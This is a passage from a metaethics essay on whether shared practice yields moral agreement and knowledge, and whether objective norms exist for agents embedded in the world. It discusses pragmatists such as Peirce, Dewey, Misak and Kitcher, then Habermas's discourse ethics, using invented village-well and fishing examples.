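# Moral agreement through shared practice, and objective morality for agents inside the world

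## The two questions and the terms needed to ask them

Metaethics studies what moral claims are, whether any are true, and how anyone could know. Two of its questions concern agreement and objectivity. The first is whether people who live together and try out their norms in practice gain moral knowledge and come to agree. The second is whether some norms hold regardless of what anyone thinks of them, and whether agents who are part of the world could discover those norms. The two questions are easy to confuse because agreement looks like evidence of moral truth, and persistent disagreement looks like evidence that there is none.

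### A dispute over a well

Suppose thirty households share one well, and in a dry year the water runs short. Some villagers want every household to draw the same number of buckets. Others, mostly from large families, want equal shares per person. They quarrel, try equal shares per household for a month, watch the biggest families run out by noon, and switch to equal shares per person, with a little kept back for the sick. By the next summer nobody argues about it.

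One could make four claims about how this story ends, none of which follows from the one before it. The first is that the villagers agree. The second is that they would still agree if they knew more and nobody were afraid to speak. The third is that they know how they ought to share the water. The fourth is that sharing by head is fair, and would have been fair even if all of them had thought otherwise.

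People may agree more out of fear than because of reasons. Perhaps the large families are also the powerful ones, and the others stopped speaking up. Philosophers therefore often ask about idealised agreement, which is the agreement people would reach under better conditions. People can dispute which conditions count as better (more information, more time, no threats, a hearing for everyone).

People can also agree on something false. All thirty households may be sure that the water is clean while it carries typhoid. A claim can also be true when people disagree about it. If half the village thinks the well will last until the rains and half thinks it will not, one half is right, although nobody can yet tell which. Both examples use water because hardly anyone doubts that there are facts about it. Moral realists and their opponents dispute whether there are also facts about fairness.

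Some facts clearly depend on what people think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* uses the example of a diamond worth $1,000. If we all thought it was worth more, it would be. The diamond is also made of carbon, and that would be true even if we all believed it was not. The village has facts like the diamond's price too. If the queue forms on the left of the well, that is a convention. Each villager joins on the left because the others do, and the right would have worked just as well.

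The price of the diamond also helps to separate knowledge from objectivity. A jeweller can know the price even though it depends on us. Likewise, the villagers might know what is fair even if fairness were something they had made together. There might also be objective moral facts that nobody is in a position to know. According to the encyclopedia entry, wanting morality to be objective is in tension with wanting guaranteed access to it, because if objective facts are those that do not depend on our thinking, we could all be mistaken about them.

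Knowledge also requires justification, which means having good enough grounds for what one believes. The philosopher Geoffrey Sayre-McCord stresses in *Coherentist Epistemology and Moral Theory* that a false belief can be justified, as when someone reasons well from misleading information. He adds that one person may justifiably believe what another justifiably rejects, given what else each believes. So the villagers may have excellent grounds for their rule and still lack knowledge if the rule is wrong.

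### Realism and its rivals

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone, or any group, thinks or feels about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) uses a looser definition, on which realists need only hold that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. It treats independence from human thought and practice as an extra commitment that some accounts add. Finlay's *Four Faces of Moral Realism* (2007) distinguishes four senses of the term and finds no single kind of independence common to the whole debate. Someone who thinks that sharing by head is right because fully rational villagers would choose it is an anti-realist on the stricter definition but could be a realist on the looser one.

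The stricter definition is based on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) calls stance-independence. A fact is stance-independent if it does not depend on any agent's beliefs or attitudes. An objective norm is then one whose validity does not depend on the attitudes of those it binds. The definition must still let moral facts depend on some mental states, because whether it is cruel to keep a child from the well depends on the child's thirst and fear. The realist claims only that judging an act wrong does not make it wrong. *Defending Moral Mind-Independence* treats this as a central feature of ordinary moral thought, and some anti-realists try to keep it too.

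Improving the judges does not make a rule stance-independent. The philosopher Terence Cuneo counts both actual and counterfactual attitudes as stances, so a rule that is right *because* the villagers would accept it after perfect deliberation is still stance-dependent. Finlay illustrates this use of "because" with musical chairs, where the winner is whoever is sitting last when the game has been played properly, and there is no earlier fact about who the winner is for the game to discover. On Finlay's reading, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam holds that a moral claim is likewise true because it agrees with the result of a correct process for solving a practical problem. A realist holds instead that a good process is one that tends to find what was already right. Putnam and the realist could agree on how the villagers deliberated and which rules they reached, and still disagree about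 whether the deliberation made those rules right or discovered that they were.

Objective moral truths also need not be the same for everyone. Relativists hold that the truth of a moral claim is relative to a person or group, and absolutists deny this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on anti-realism describes someone who is both a relativist and a realist, because they believe that different duties bind different castes and that the universe simply is that way.

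Realists disagree about what kind of facts moral facts are. Naturalist realists hold that they are facts about the natural world, such as facts about human needs, and that they can have effects. If unfair sharing just is sharing that leaves some people thirsty while others have water to spare, then unfairness can help explain why the village started quarrelling. Non-naturalist realists hold that moral facts exist in addition to the natural facts and, on the standard version, cause nothing. Thirst, resentment and beliefs about unfairness would then fully explain the quarrel, and the unfairness itself would be a further fact that played no part in causing it. "Natural" is hard to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* lists eight proposed definitions of a natural property without settling on one. Among them are that the natural sciences study it, that we can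 know it only through experience, and that it confers causal powers. The causal definition matters most for questions about knowledge, because a fact with effects can leave traces for someone to find.

Anti-realism is the view that there are no moral truths independent of attitudes or practices. It comes in three main forms:

- Non-cognitivists deny that moral judgements aim at truth at all. For A. J. Ayer, "stealing money is wrong" amounts to "stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval.
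- Error theorists think that moral judgements do aim at truth and always miss, much as an atheist thinks of claims about what God wants, since the world lacks the properties they ascribe.
- Non-objectivists accept moral facts but take them to be more like the diamond's price than its chemistry. Most constructivists, who derive moral truths from what people would accept from some suitable point of view, belong here on the stricter definition of realism.

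Of the three, only non-objectivism leaves room for moral knowledge as philosophers usually define it, as justified true belief.

### Convergence and shared practice

Convergence happens when moral views that start out different move towards the same view, either in fact or under stated ideal conditions. Whether moral views converge is a separate question from whether realism is true. The forum post *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* shows this by pairing realists with anti-realists who expect the same outcome. A Kantian anti-realist and a naturalist realist can both expect everyone to reach the same ideals after enough reflection of the right kind, and disagree only about whether those ideals are the moral truth. A Humean anti-realist and a non-naturalist realist can both expect people to keep disagreeing for ever, though the realist thinks one of the views is true.

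The post also breaks convergence into smaller, separate questions. Can a series of arguments lead people to radically different moral views that they are then content with? Could one such series bring everyone to the same view? And if it could, might another series, just as acceptable to everyone, have led them to different views? If so, where people end up would depend partly on which arguments they happened to hear first.

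Reflection is one way to reach agreement. The villagers took another way, living under a rule to see how it worked. A shared practice is a norm-governed activity that several people carry out in the same environment and whose results they can all encounter. Drawing water is a clear example, because neighbours can see when a household runs out by noon. People conduct an experiment in living when they try out a norm or a way of life and judge it by what living under it is like.

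Three bodies of theory explain moral agreement differently. Pragmatists such as Charles Sanders Peirce, John Dewey and Philip Kitcher base it on tested results, because people come to accept the norms that best resolve the problems of their life together. Discourse ethics, the theory of Jürgen Habermas and Karl-Otto Apel, bases it on free argument. Habermas (1998) holds that a norm can claim validity only if everyone concerned could agree to it as participants in such argument. Coherentists base agreement on fit among beliefs. In their view, people have reason to agree to the extent that adjusting their principles and their judgements about cases to fit each other leads them to the same view. The end state of this adjustment is called reflective equilibrium.

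Coherentism is usually a claim about justification only. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* distinguishes it from the coherence theory of truth, on which a claim is true if and only if it coheres with a certain set of other claims. A coherentist about justification can therefore be a moral realist.

### Agents inside the world

The villagers are judging a situation they are part of. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of rational agents, shows what this involves by contrasting two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he observes only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold in his mind the entire game and every other game he might be playing, so he can be unsure only about which one it is. He never has to think about himself, because he is not part of the game.

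Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, is an exact version of Alexei. The agent considers every environment a computer program could generate, gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup> so that simpler ones count for more, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run AIXI itself, so it is more powerful than any of the environments it reasons about and could not be part of one.

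Emmy, the other character, is an embedded agent. Such an agent is part of the world it models and acts on, and it cannot view that world from outside. Demski and Garrabrant list four features of embedded agents. They have no well-defined input and output channels, they are smaller than their environment, they can reason about and improve themselves, and they are made of the same sort of parts as everything else.

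Standard Bayesian reasoning starts from a stock of complete hypotheses about the world and discards those that observation contradicts. Emmy is too small to store even one complete and accurate hypothesis, so her stock doesn't include the truth. Being part of the world also makes it harder for her to reason about her choices. Offered either five dollars or ten, she should obviously take the ten. But if she knows herself so well that she is certain to take the ten, the probability of her taking the five is zero, and the usual formula for what she could expect if she took it, P(B|A) = P(B & A)/P(A), gives 0/0. She therefore cannot use the formula to compare taking the ten with taking the five.

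The paper is about rational agency, not ethics, but people who make moral judgements are in Emmy's position. The villagers' opinions about fairness are events in the village, caused by upbringing, interest and habit. Nobody can compare those opinions with the norm from outside. This hardly matters for beliefs about typhoid, because the bacteria make people ill and can be seen under a microscope, so people can use these effects to correct their beliefs. The access problem is whether the villagers could correct their opinions about fairness in a similar way if the norm holds independently of them, and the answer depends largely on whether moral facts have effects.

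Alexei's position doesn't solve everything, though. In Hutter's model the environment supplies a reward along with each observation, so the agent never has to ask what is worth pursuing. Without the reward, an outsider with a perfect model of the village would know every consequence of every rule for sharing water and might still wonder which rule was fair.

### What the evidence could bear on

Surveys record what people believe, so they give direct evidence of how much people agree and, if repeated, of whether their views are converging. Researchers can also use them to ask whether ordinary people think morality is objective, but a widespread belief that it is would not show that it is. That belief is also hard to measure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on anti-realism, many of the studies that set out to measure it seem to have measured belief in absolutism instead.

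Historians can show how an agreement came about. It matters whether the villagers changed their rule because of what they saw in the trial month or because the large families threatened them, since only the first gives them the kind of grounds that knowledge requires. Historians cannot run the year again without the trial, but experimenters can do something close to that by giving some groups, but not others, information or time to deliberate. Experiments therefore come nearest to providing evidence about idealised agreement, although no real group meets the ideal. Experimenters can also test whether groups settle on a single rule when any of several would have served. To the extent that groups do, agreement alone is weak evidence that anyone has discovered anything.

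None of this evidence yields a moral conclusion by itself. As Hume argued, no "ought" follows from an "is" unless another "ought" is among the premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on realism points out that biology and psychology are in the same position. Non-biological premises never entail a biological conclusion, yet nobody infers that biological claims can't be justified. The gap is therefore a reason to be careful about what the findings support, but not a reason to ignore them. Realists and anti-realists both claim to explain why moral disagreement takes the form it does, so facts about that form can favour one side once argument has established what each side predicts.

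## The pragmatist argument that tested practice yields moral knowledge

The villagers who share the well changed their rule after living under it for a month. Pragmatists in ethics hold that a change like this can be a gain in moral knowledge, and that people who test their norms together will tend to agree. Their argument has five steps:

1. People adopt a norm to solve a problem in their life together, such as a well that cannot supply everyone.
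2. Living under the norm has results. With equal shares per household, the biggest families run out of water by noon.
3. The people who live with these results judge them.
4. They keep the norm if they are satisfied and revise it if they are not.
5. People who face the same problems in the same environment meet much the same results, and this pushes them towards similar norms.

Most of these steps are empirical claims. Historians can check who ran short of water under a rule and whether the villagers then changed it, and they can compare villages with similar wells to see whether their rules became more alike. But where a norm is only a convention, like which side people queue on, the same problem can lead two villages to different norms, and each will have good reason to keep its own.

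The villagers applied a standard of success when they judged the results. They could see who ran short, but they could not see in the same way that this counted against the rule. Someone who believed that large families should bear the consequences of their size could have called the month a success. Historians can record that the villagers were unhappy and changed the rule, but anyone who calls the change an improvement is trusting the villagers' judgement. Even calling the shortage a problem involves a standard, though a modest one, since nearly everybody wants water. Pragmatists therefore have to explain where the standard comes from, and their theories differ most on this point.

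### Norms as hypotheses

Charles Sanders Peirce, the American logician who founded pragmatism, supplied the account of truth behind the argument. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), he identified truth with the opinion on which everyone who investigates would finally agree. Truth therefore does not depend on what people think now, because even an opinion that everyone holds today may not survive further inquiry. Rydenfelt (2023), in *Pragmatism and Experimental Bioethics*, traces pragmatism to Peirce's related claim that beliefs are habits of action, so that a meaningful claim must make some conceivable difference in practice. On Peirce's account of truth, "sharing by head is fair" is true if people who kept trying out and arguing about ways of sharing would settle on it. Peirce himself hesitated to extend this account to morality. Although he counted ethics among the sciences of right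 and wrong, he at one time thought that people should let instinct and sentiment, rather than inquiry, guide their moral conduct.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should be free to try different ways of living, provided they do not harm others, because practice shows what a way of life is worth. Where everyone follows one custom, nobody has anything to compare it with. As a utilitarian, Mill could compare ways of living by happiness, which he considered the final test of conduct. Pragmatists cannot assume this standard, because they want to test it too.

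John Dewey did most to turn these ideas into a method. He thought of moral principles as hypotheses that a community tests by acting on them. According to Rydenfelt, Dewey held that to value something is to be ready to make an effort to get it, so other people can observe what someone values. A policy is then a proposal to reach some end by some means. Acting on it tests whether the means lead to the end. Dewey thought it also tests the end, because people who get what they wanted sometimes find it was not worth having, or not worth what they did to get it. The testing continues even when they are content, since an end, once reached, becomes a means to further ends.

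The bioethicist John Arras objected that this is a poor analogy with science. We can predict what kind of society we will get if we live by certain values, and the prediction may come true whatever those values are. For example, equal shares per household did give each household the same number of buckets. Rydenfelt finds the same problem in a defence of Dewey that uses the example of a surgeon who watches a video of the operation and checks how well the patient is recovering. The surgeon can learn whether the operation helped the patient recover, but has assumed from the start that recovery was the good to aim at.

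Rydenfelt answers that people's feelings can serve as the missing observations. Someone sees a child turned away from the well, feels indignant, and on that basis judges that the rule is wrong. The judgement may be mistaken, but unlike a count of buckets, it is evidence about whether the end was worth pursuing. One could object that people feel indignant because of the moral views they already hold. Rydenfelt accepts that culture shapes feelings, but points out that it also shapes scientific observation, and scientists have still reached objective conclusions. We also know some conditions that distort feelings, such as being drunk or being close to one of the people involved.

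This makes moral tests more like scientific ones than Arras allowed. But we can find out that a thermometer reads too high by measuring the temperature in another way, whereas deciding that a father's indignation on behalf of his own child is too strong requires a moral judgement about how much indignation the case deserves. Rydenfelt would say that scientists also rely on background assumptions whenever they test a hypothesis, and that people can later revise any of these assumptions, including moral principles. That is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't guarantee that people who start from very different assumptions will reach the same norms by revising them.

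### Whose experience counts

The philosopher Cheryl Misak tries to derive part of the standard from what it is to assert something. Klenk (2021) reconstructs her argument in *Pragmatism and Moral Objectivity* as follows. Anyone who sincerely asserts a claim is aiming at the truth. A true belief is one that would still fit best with all experience and argument if we inquired as far as we fruitfully could. To reach such beliefs, we have to take account of all the available evidence. Our own experience is only a small part of that evidence, so we have to consider everyone's.

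Misak ties truth to what would stand up to human experience, not to whatever people end up agreeing on, so a village's agreement out of fear does not make its beliefs true. Klenk calls this standard objective because its verdicts do not ultimately depend on anyone's personal outlook. This is a weaker sense of "objective" than the realist's, since truth still depends on human experience.

Klenk tests the argument on Caligula, whom philosophers often imagine as a perfectly consistent emperor whose only aim is to make others suffer. Someone who requires only consistency has no grounds to criticize him. Misak can say that Caligula's belief in torture would fail once his victims' experience is taken into account. If Caligula asks why their experience should count, Klenk answers that Caligula is making an assertion, and that anyone who makes an assertion should expose it to as much experience as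 possible.

However, someone can treat people's experience as evidence without caring about it. Caligula, who wants his victims to suffer, could interview them to learn exactly how much torture hurts. The argument from assertion requires him to collect this evidence, but it gives him no reason to treat their pain as evidence against torture. Klenk discusses a similar difficulty, using the example of people who enjoy tormenting animals. They expect the experience of future generations who also enjoy it to support their view. Their opponents expect the opposite, and neither side knows better than the other how inquiry would end. Klenk leaves open how to combine different people's experiences and which to include. He also concedes that if careful inquiry led us to believe that animal pain does not matter, pragmatists would have to accept this as the best we could do.

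Diana Heney, who also builds on Peirce, gives moral inquiry more to start from. Syndicate's *Experience, Moral Truths, and Principled Pragmatism*, a symposium on her book *Toward a Pragmatist Metaethics* (2016), includes an exchange between Heney and her critic Sabeen Ahmed about how far such inquiry can settle moral questions. Heney thinks some reasons hold in every case. Justice always counts in favour of an act, and abusiveness always counts against it. Inquirers bring these reasons to a moral question and work out what they require. Ahmed asks how inquirers would then tell which act is correct, and gives the example of Adolf Eichmann, whom an Israeli court sentenced to hang for his part in the murder of Europe's Jews. Life imprisonment might also have served justice, and some people find any execution repugnant. Ahmed adds that if the community's majority decides, it is hard to see how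 a movement that begins as a minority could ever be right.

Heney replies that individuals cannot expect to see clearly on their own what justice requires, but she agrees that real communities may be insular and unreliable. She wants to improve them by bringing together people whose lives differ, and she suspects that at least part of what should inform moral judgement does not depend on minds. Bringing such people together is sensible, because people who live differently notice different results. But it does not settle whose judgement to accept when they all know the results and still disagree about Eichmann.

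### Kitcher's history of ethics

Philip Kitcher looks for the standard in the history of ethics. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he argues that ethics began as a remedy for a particular problem, and that we can measure moral progress by how well our norms deal with it. Our distant ancestors were able to live in small groups of mixed age and sex because they had some capacity for psychological altruism, Kitcher's term for adjusting one's desires in response to what others want. But they were altruistic only towards some people and on some occasions. Kitcher calls it an altruism failure when someone doesn't respond to another's wishes in this way.

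Such failures led to quarrels, and making up took time. Smith's *Function and Truth in Ethics* quotes a passage from the book in which Kitcher describes chimpanzees that spend up to six hours a day huddled together when their group is tense. Once human beings could follow rules, they had a better way, because a rule can prevent a quarrel that grooming could only repair afterwards. Kitcher imagines the members of a band discussing these rules on roughly equal terms at least fifty thousand years ago, each with a say because the band could not afford to lose anyone's cooperation. He offers evidence for parts of this history and presents other parts only as a way things could have happened. In *Afterthoughts. Reply to Comments*, Kitcher (2012) complains that some critics confuse the two.

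On this account, ethics is a kind of technology whose original function was to remedy altruism failures. People make moral progress when they get better at performing that function, or one that ethics has acquired since. They can do this without a perfect code to aim at, much as engineers have improved the bicycle without a final design in mind.

Kitcher then defines moral truth in terms of progress, whereas most philosophers would define progress as the discovery of more moral truths. On his definition, a moral statement is true if people would adopt the corresponding rule in a progressive change and keep it through an indefinite series of further progressive changes. His main example is the vague principle that telling the truth is good and lying is bad. Kitcher expects every progressive change to preserve this principle, because lies will tend to frustrate somebody's wishes as long as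 people live together and need information from one another.

The theory is close to Peirce's, since in both a true claim is one that would last, but Kitcher can say more about what it has to last through. He also argues that the standard is not mysterious. We can know by observation and reasoning that the tensions of early group life would have frustrated almost anyone, whatever they wanted, just as we know that normal human beings have 23 pairs of chromosomes. If a critic objects that "normal" is already evaluative, Kitcher doesn't mind, because nobody is puzzled about how we know such things.

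### From punishing the family to punishing the wrongdoer

One of Kitcher's examples of progress is a change in the idea of retribution. Smith describes it as a move from "an eye for an eye", which allowed people other than the wrongdoer to be punished, to a rule that the wrongdoer must bear the punishment. If a man killed his neighbour's son, the old rule allowed the neighbour to have the killer's son put to death, while the new rule required the killer himself to be punished.

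The old rule may have been useful, since it gives a man a reason not to kill and limits what the injured family may take in return. But it produces an altruism failure of its own, because the killer's son has done nothing and nobody considers his wish to live. According to Smith, each of Kitcher's examples of progress extends concern to people whom others had left out, although they were candidates for it all along. The son is such a person. If the new rule restrains killers about as well as the old one did and spares their children, it better serves what Kitcher takes to be the purpose of ethics. And if every later progressive change would keep the new rule, then it is true that nobody should be punished for a relative's crime. The people who changed the rule need not have thought in these terms, because Kitcher believes that most moral progress has been blind.

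So far the case looks like a matter of fact. But suppose the old rule had prevented more killings, because many fathers fear more for their sons than for themselves. Giving it up would then have led to more killings and quarrels, but it would have spared innocent sons from punishment. Whether that would have been progress depends on exactly what the function of ethics is.

### One function or two

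Buchanan (2012), in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical*, objects that Kitcher describes the function of ethics in two ways. Sometimes it is to remedy altruism failures in order to avoid their social costs, such as fights and the effort of making peace. At other times it is to remedy altruism failures whatever the costs. The two descriptions diverge when a ruler keeps the peace by terror. The ruler's subjects no longer dare to make trouble when others ignore their wishes, so the costs fall while the failures continue. Kitcher denies that this is moral progress, because it treats the symptoms and not the altruism failures themselves.

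Buchanan thinks Kitcher overlooks the difference because he assumes that people started out equal. If every adult in a band could threaten to stop cooperating, the band could avoid trouble only by considering everyone's wishes, so the two functions required the same thing. Once some people could dominate others, it became possible to avoid trouble without considering everyone's wishes. Kitcher can say that ethics exists to avoid social costs, which gives him a starting point free of moral assumptions, but then he cannot explain why the ruler's solution does not count as a success. If he says instead that ethics exists to respond to everybody's wishes for their own sake, he can condemn the ruler, but he seems to have put a moral commitment into the story at the beginning.

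Kitcher replies that Buchanan's idea of an altruism failure is too demanding. Altruism varies in how much weight a person gives to others' wishes, whose wishes get any weight, and in which situations. An altruism failure is a lack of response somewhere in this range, and people can recognise one without first deciding that everybody's wishes matter equally. The early bands had to address the underlying cause of their troubles because it produced so many different ones, just as a doctor has to treat a parasitic infection and not only the pain. They had to listen to all their members because they could not in fact have solved the problem otherwise.

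This answers the charge that Kitcher had built morality into his starting point. It does less to explain why the original function should still be our standard now that a ruler can keep order without listening to everyone. Kitcher describes the inequality of roughly the last ten thousand years as a distortion of the ethical project. But a change of function is not always a distortion, and calling it one assumes that the old function ought to have continued. Buchanan suggests that reasoning about their norms may have led people to value responding to one another for its own sake. Kitcher admits that he had left such reasoning out of his picture of moral discussion and agrees that it belongs there.

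Smith takes the function to be cooperation and concludes that, on Kitcher's definition, many of Kitcher's own beliefs must be false. People can ignore enormous amounts of pain, especially in animals, and still cooperate perfectly well. So relieving pain would be good only as far as cooperation requires, not wherever pain occurs. Similarly, women would be men's equals only to the extent that men's failure to treat them as equals would interfere with cooperation. Smith adds that a belief in full equality might even help to keep women in a lower position, if it led them to stop pressing for changes and trust men to make them. Kitcher could avoid Smith's conclusion by insisting that the function is responsiveness to others and not cooperation as such, but he would then have to answer Buchanan's question of what gives that function its authority.

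The theory also depends on the history being right. The reviewer of Kitcher's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews mentions other possible origins for our capacity to follow norms, such as avoiding poisons and parasites, or eating together without disgusting one another. If one of these were the actual origin, remedying altruism failures would not be the original function, and Kitcher could no longer appeal to it as something outside our present opinions. O'Connor, Fulton and colleagues, in *Deus Ex Machina*, think it more likely that early norms served coordination in general and grew out of daily dealings without any discussion round the fire. Kitcher grants that a good deal of coordination came first, but he wants to explain the origin of rules that people reflect on and apply, and he says animals and people can behave well without these. He also says that coordination usually breaks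 down because somebody failed to respond to others. O'Connor and colleagues object that this makes the term "altruism failure" too broad, and note that Kitcher at one point counts even neglecting one's own talents as a possible altruism failure.

### Whether progress can last

Kitcher's definition of truth requires norms that would survive every later progressive change. Braddock and Rosenberg (2012), in *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, doubt that we can count on such norms existing. Scientists can hope to converge because the laws of nature stay the same while they investigate them, but the conditions that norms have to suit change. A white coat helps a polar bear in the Arctic but makes it easy to see when the snow melts, and a norm that remedies altruism failures today could likewise become useless or harmful.

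They imagine two futures. In one, an invention such as cold fusion has ended scarcity, and altruism failures no longer do significant harm. The norms against them would have no function, yet most people would say that the norms were still right. In the other, resources are extremely scarce. If two people have enough food for only one, a rule of equal sharing may kill both. Norms might then change back and forth with conditions and never settle.

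Kitcher answers with the example of honesty. He admits he is assuming that people will go on living together and needing information from each other, which he regards as part of the human condition. Self-sufficient angels would have no use for ethics, and if we became like them, the ethical project would be over. While it continues, some version of the principle of honesty will be worth keeping. He leaves open whether other familiar maxims would also survive.

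The reply is convincing for honesty, partly because the principle is so vague. Two people who both accept it may disagree about nearly every particular lie. The rule against punishing relatives is more definite. To show that it is true in Kitcher's sense, one would need to argue that no future society, however poor or disorderly, could make progress by giving it up, which would require a great deal of knowledge. Even if the argument worked, the rule would be true because of lasting facts about human life together, which is a more modest kind of objectivity than most realists want. Kitcher says that there is no source of moral truth outside the decisions of the community that carries on the project, which makes him an anti-realist on the stricter definition.

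### From "is" to "ought"

Hume's warning against deriving an "ought" from an "is" seems to apply to Kitcher, who begins with prehistoric quarrels and ends with recommendations about education and inequality. O'Connor and colleagues grant that his idea of progress works well enough as long as ethics has a single function, or several compatible ones. People can then find out by ordinary inquiry which norms perform better. But functions conflict, as when equal distribution serves the original function of remedying altruism failures while unequal rewards may increase the community's total resources. The idea of performing a function better gives us no way to choose between conflicting functions.

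Kitcher prefers the original one. O'Connor and colleagues say he supports this choice by its coherence and its continuity with the ethical project so far. They find coherence undemanding, because many simple, harsh codes are coherent. Continuity rules out much more, but they see it as unavoidable in practice, not as a reason to think a norm is right. Their example is the end of "an eye for an eye", which they argue we would still call progress if it had made our ethical practice less coherent and had broken sharply with the past. In their view, we approve of the change because it agrees with values we hold now, and a history of how ethics began adds nothing to the authority of those values.

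Kitcher replies that Hume's problem is the wrong one because it assumes that people start with facts alone and must derive their first moral conclusion from them. Nobody has ever been in that position. We all grow up with a mixture of factual beliefs and moral commitments and revise them as we go, like sailors rebuilding their ship at sea. The useful question is how a group should revise what it already accepts when it learns something new. History can help by showing people that they are not doing what they thought they were doing. Kitcher compares such revision with the two decades in which chemists gave up the theory of phlogiston, a substance supposedly released in burning, in favour of Lavoisier's chemistry. They had good reasons for the change, although they didn't reach it by any formal rule of inference. He offers his own moral conclusions as proposals for others to discuss, and says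 that no philosopher can settle the matter alone.

This seems an accurate account of how people reason. The villagers already thought that nobody should go thirsty, and then learned which rule left people thirsty. But a conclusion that rests partly on prior commitments will carry little weight with people who do not share them. O'Connor and colleagues accept this. They would defend the end of slavery by pointing to what slavery did to people, but they admit that this may not persuade someone whose basic values are very different. Kitcher hopes that the history of ethics can add some further support, and it can for readers who already want to continue the project he describes. But someone who wants to put another function of ethics first can accept the whole history and still refuse to continue that project.

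### Judging how people changed their minds

Elizabeth Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes that we can recognise progress without first assuming which norms are better, by looking at the process by which people changed a norm. If they changed it because they learned or discovered something, we have a reason to believe the new norm is an improvement. She names two such processes, the reduction of bias and experiments in living, and illustrates both with the abolition of slavery.

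We can sometimes detect bias without deciding the moral question. Suppose a villager favours equal shares per household while his household is small, then changes sides when his sister moves in with her six children. Whichever rule is fair, his opinion depended on his interest. We can also detect bias in people who refuse to hear evidence or who hold on to factual errors that suit them. If villagers give up a rule when such influences weaken, that counts against the rule, even if we did not already know that it was unfair.

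Other charges of bias depend on a moral view. A slaveholder who says that his slaves are content but will not let anyone ask them is avoiding evidence, and we can criticise him for that without taking a moral view. Another may admit that his slaves are miserable but deny that it matters. To call him biased, we have to hold that he ought to give weight to their misery, which is what he disputes. As in Caligula's case, better information will not resolve the disagreement.

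Experiments in living help most when the defenders of a norm have said what they expect to happen. Defenders of the old rule of punishment might claim that families would never stop fighting if killers' sons were safe. If the village then punishes only the killers and the fighting stops, they have lost the argument by their own standard. This test is not circular, because nobody had to assume that the son's life was worth as much as anyone else's, and it can produce agreement among people who began with different values.

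People's reports that they are happier under the new norm are less conclusive. People get used to the rules they live under, so they may approve of a rule because they are used to it, not because they have found it to be better. People in a village that had adopted the opposite rule might now be just as satisfied. Asking people who have lived under both rules, especially those who lost by the change, can reduce this worry, although their upbringing will have shaped their answers too.

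Anderson's method therefore avoids the circle when the two sides share some standard, or when one side's view depends on a mistake that its holders would want to correct. Many moral disputes are partly like this, because people who defend a norm usually say something about its effects. But a man may believe that honour requires killing a son in return for a son, whatever the consequences. Because he has made no prediction, a year without killings will not show him that he was wrong.

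## Habermas's discourse ethics

No experiment in living will refute the man who believes that honour requires a son for a son. Other people can still ask him to justify his rule to everyone who would have to live under it, including the son who would die. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas and his colleague Karl-Otto Apel built discourse ethics on this demand.

Discourse ethics revises Immanuel Kant's theory that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. One person can apply Kant's test alone. Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, objects that Kant assumed anyone could imagine being in anyone else's situation. That may work among people who live and think alike. But where people have different religions and ideas of a good life, someone who tries to imagine the others' situations will often misunderstand them, so the others have to speak for themselves.

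### The two principles

An argument about norms is a practical discourse if the participants are trying to convince one another with reasons, and not to win or to strike a bargain. Habermas states two principles about it:

- The discourse principle, (D): a norm can claim to be valid only if all those concerned could accept it as participants in a practical discourse.
- The principle of universalisation, (U): a norm is valid if and only if all those concerned could jointly and freely accept the consequences and side effects that its general observance would foreseeably have for each person's interests and values.

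(D) makes validity depend on possible agreement, and (U) adds what the participants should argue about, which is what would happen to each person if everybody followed the norm. "Jointly" means that each participant has to consider the consequences from everyone's point of view, and Habermas adds that they must be willing to revise how they describe themselves and others. He contrasts the result with a contract, which people may sign for different private reasons, because the participants in a discourse are looking for reasons that count for all of them.

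Habermas's 1983 version of (U) also required that people prefer the norm's consequences to those of the known alternatives, and he inferred (D) from (U). By 1992, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he had reversed the order. (D) now applied to every norm of action, including legal ones, and (U) was the principle specifically for morality.

Neither principle supplies any norms. *Habermas' Theory of Discourse Ethics* quotes his description of practical discourse as a procedure for testing hypothetical norms, "not for producing justified norms". Participants bring norms to the discourse from their own lives and disputes.

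### The ideal speech situation

In the early 1970s Habermas used the term "ideal speech situation" for a discussion that meets these conditions:

- Everyone who could make a relevant contribution may take part.
- All participants have an equal chance to contribute. They may question or introduce any assertion, and they may express their attitudes, desires and needs.
- The participants mean what they say, and they do not deceive themselves either.
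- Nobody faces coercion, from inside the discussion or outside it, so only the better reasons lead people to say yes or no.

Real discussions rarely meet these conditions, and nobody could be certain that one had. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* reports that he came to regret the term because it suggests an actual state that real discussions should approach. He preferred to describe the conditions as assumptions that people have to make whenever they treat an argument as a serious test. These assumptions are usually false, but they still affect what people do. For example, if villagers learn that a rich buyer told two families to keep quiet at a meeting, they have a reason to reopen the question.

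### An invented example: a catch limit

In an invented example, three boats fish in one bay and the stock is falling. Everyone accepts that the stock would recover if the boats together landed no more than 320 kg a day. Ines has a large boat, a crew of four and a loan to repay. Tomas fishes alone. Ruth fishes with her brother, and their family believes it is wrong to waste an animal you have killed. Somebody proposes that each boat may land 100 kg a day and must throw the rest back. The table shows this proposal and two later ones, in kilograms a day.

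| | Usual catch | Needed to cover costs | 100 per boat | 40 per person aboard | No limit for lone fishers, 37 per person for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines (five aboard) | 300 | 150 | 100 | 200 | 185 |
| Tomas (alone) | 60 | 35 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Ruth (two aboard) | 120 | 60 | 100 | 80 | 74 |
| Total | 480 | | 260 | 320 | 319 |

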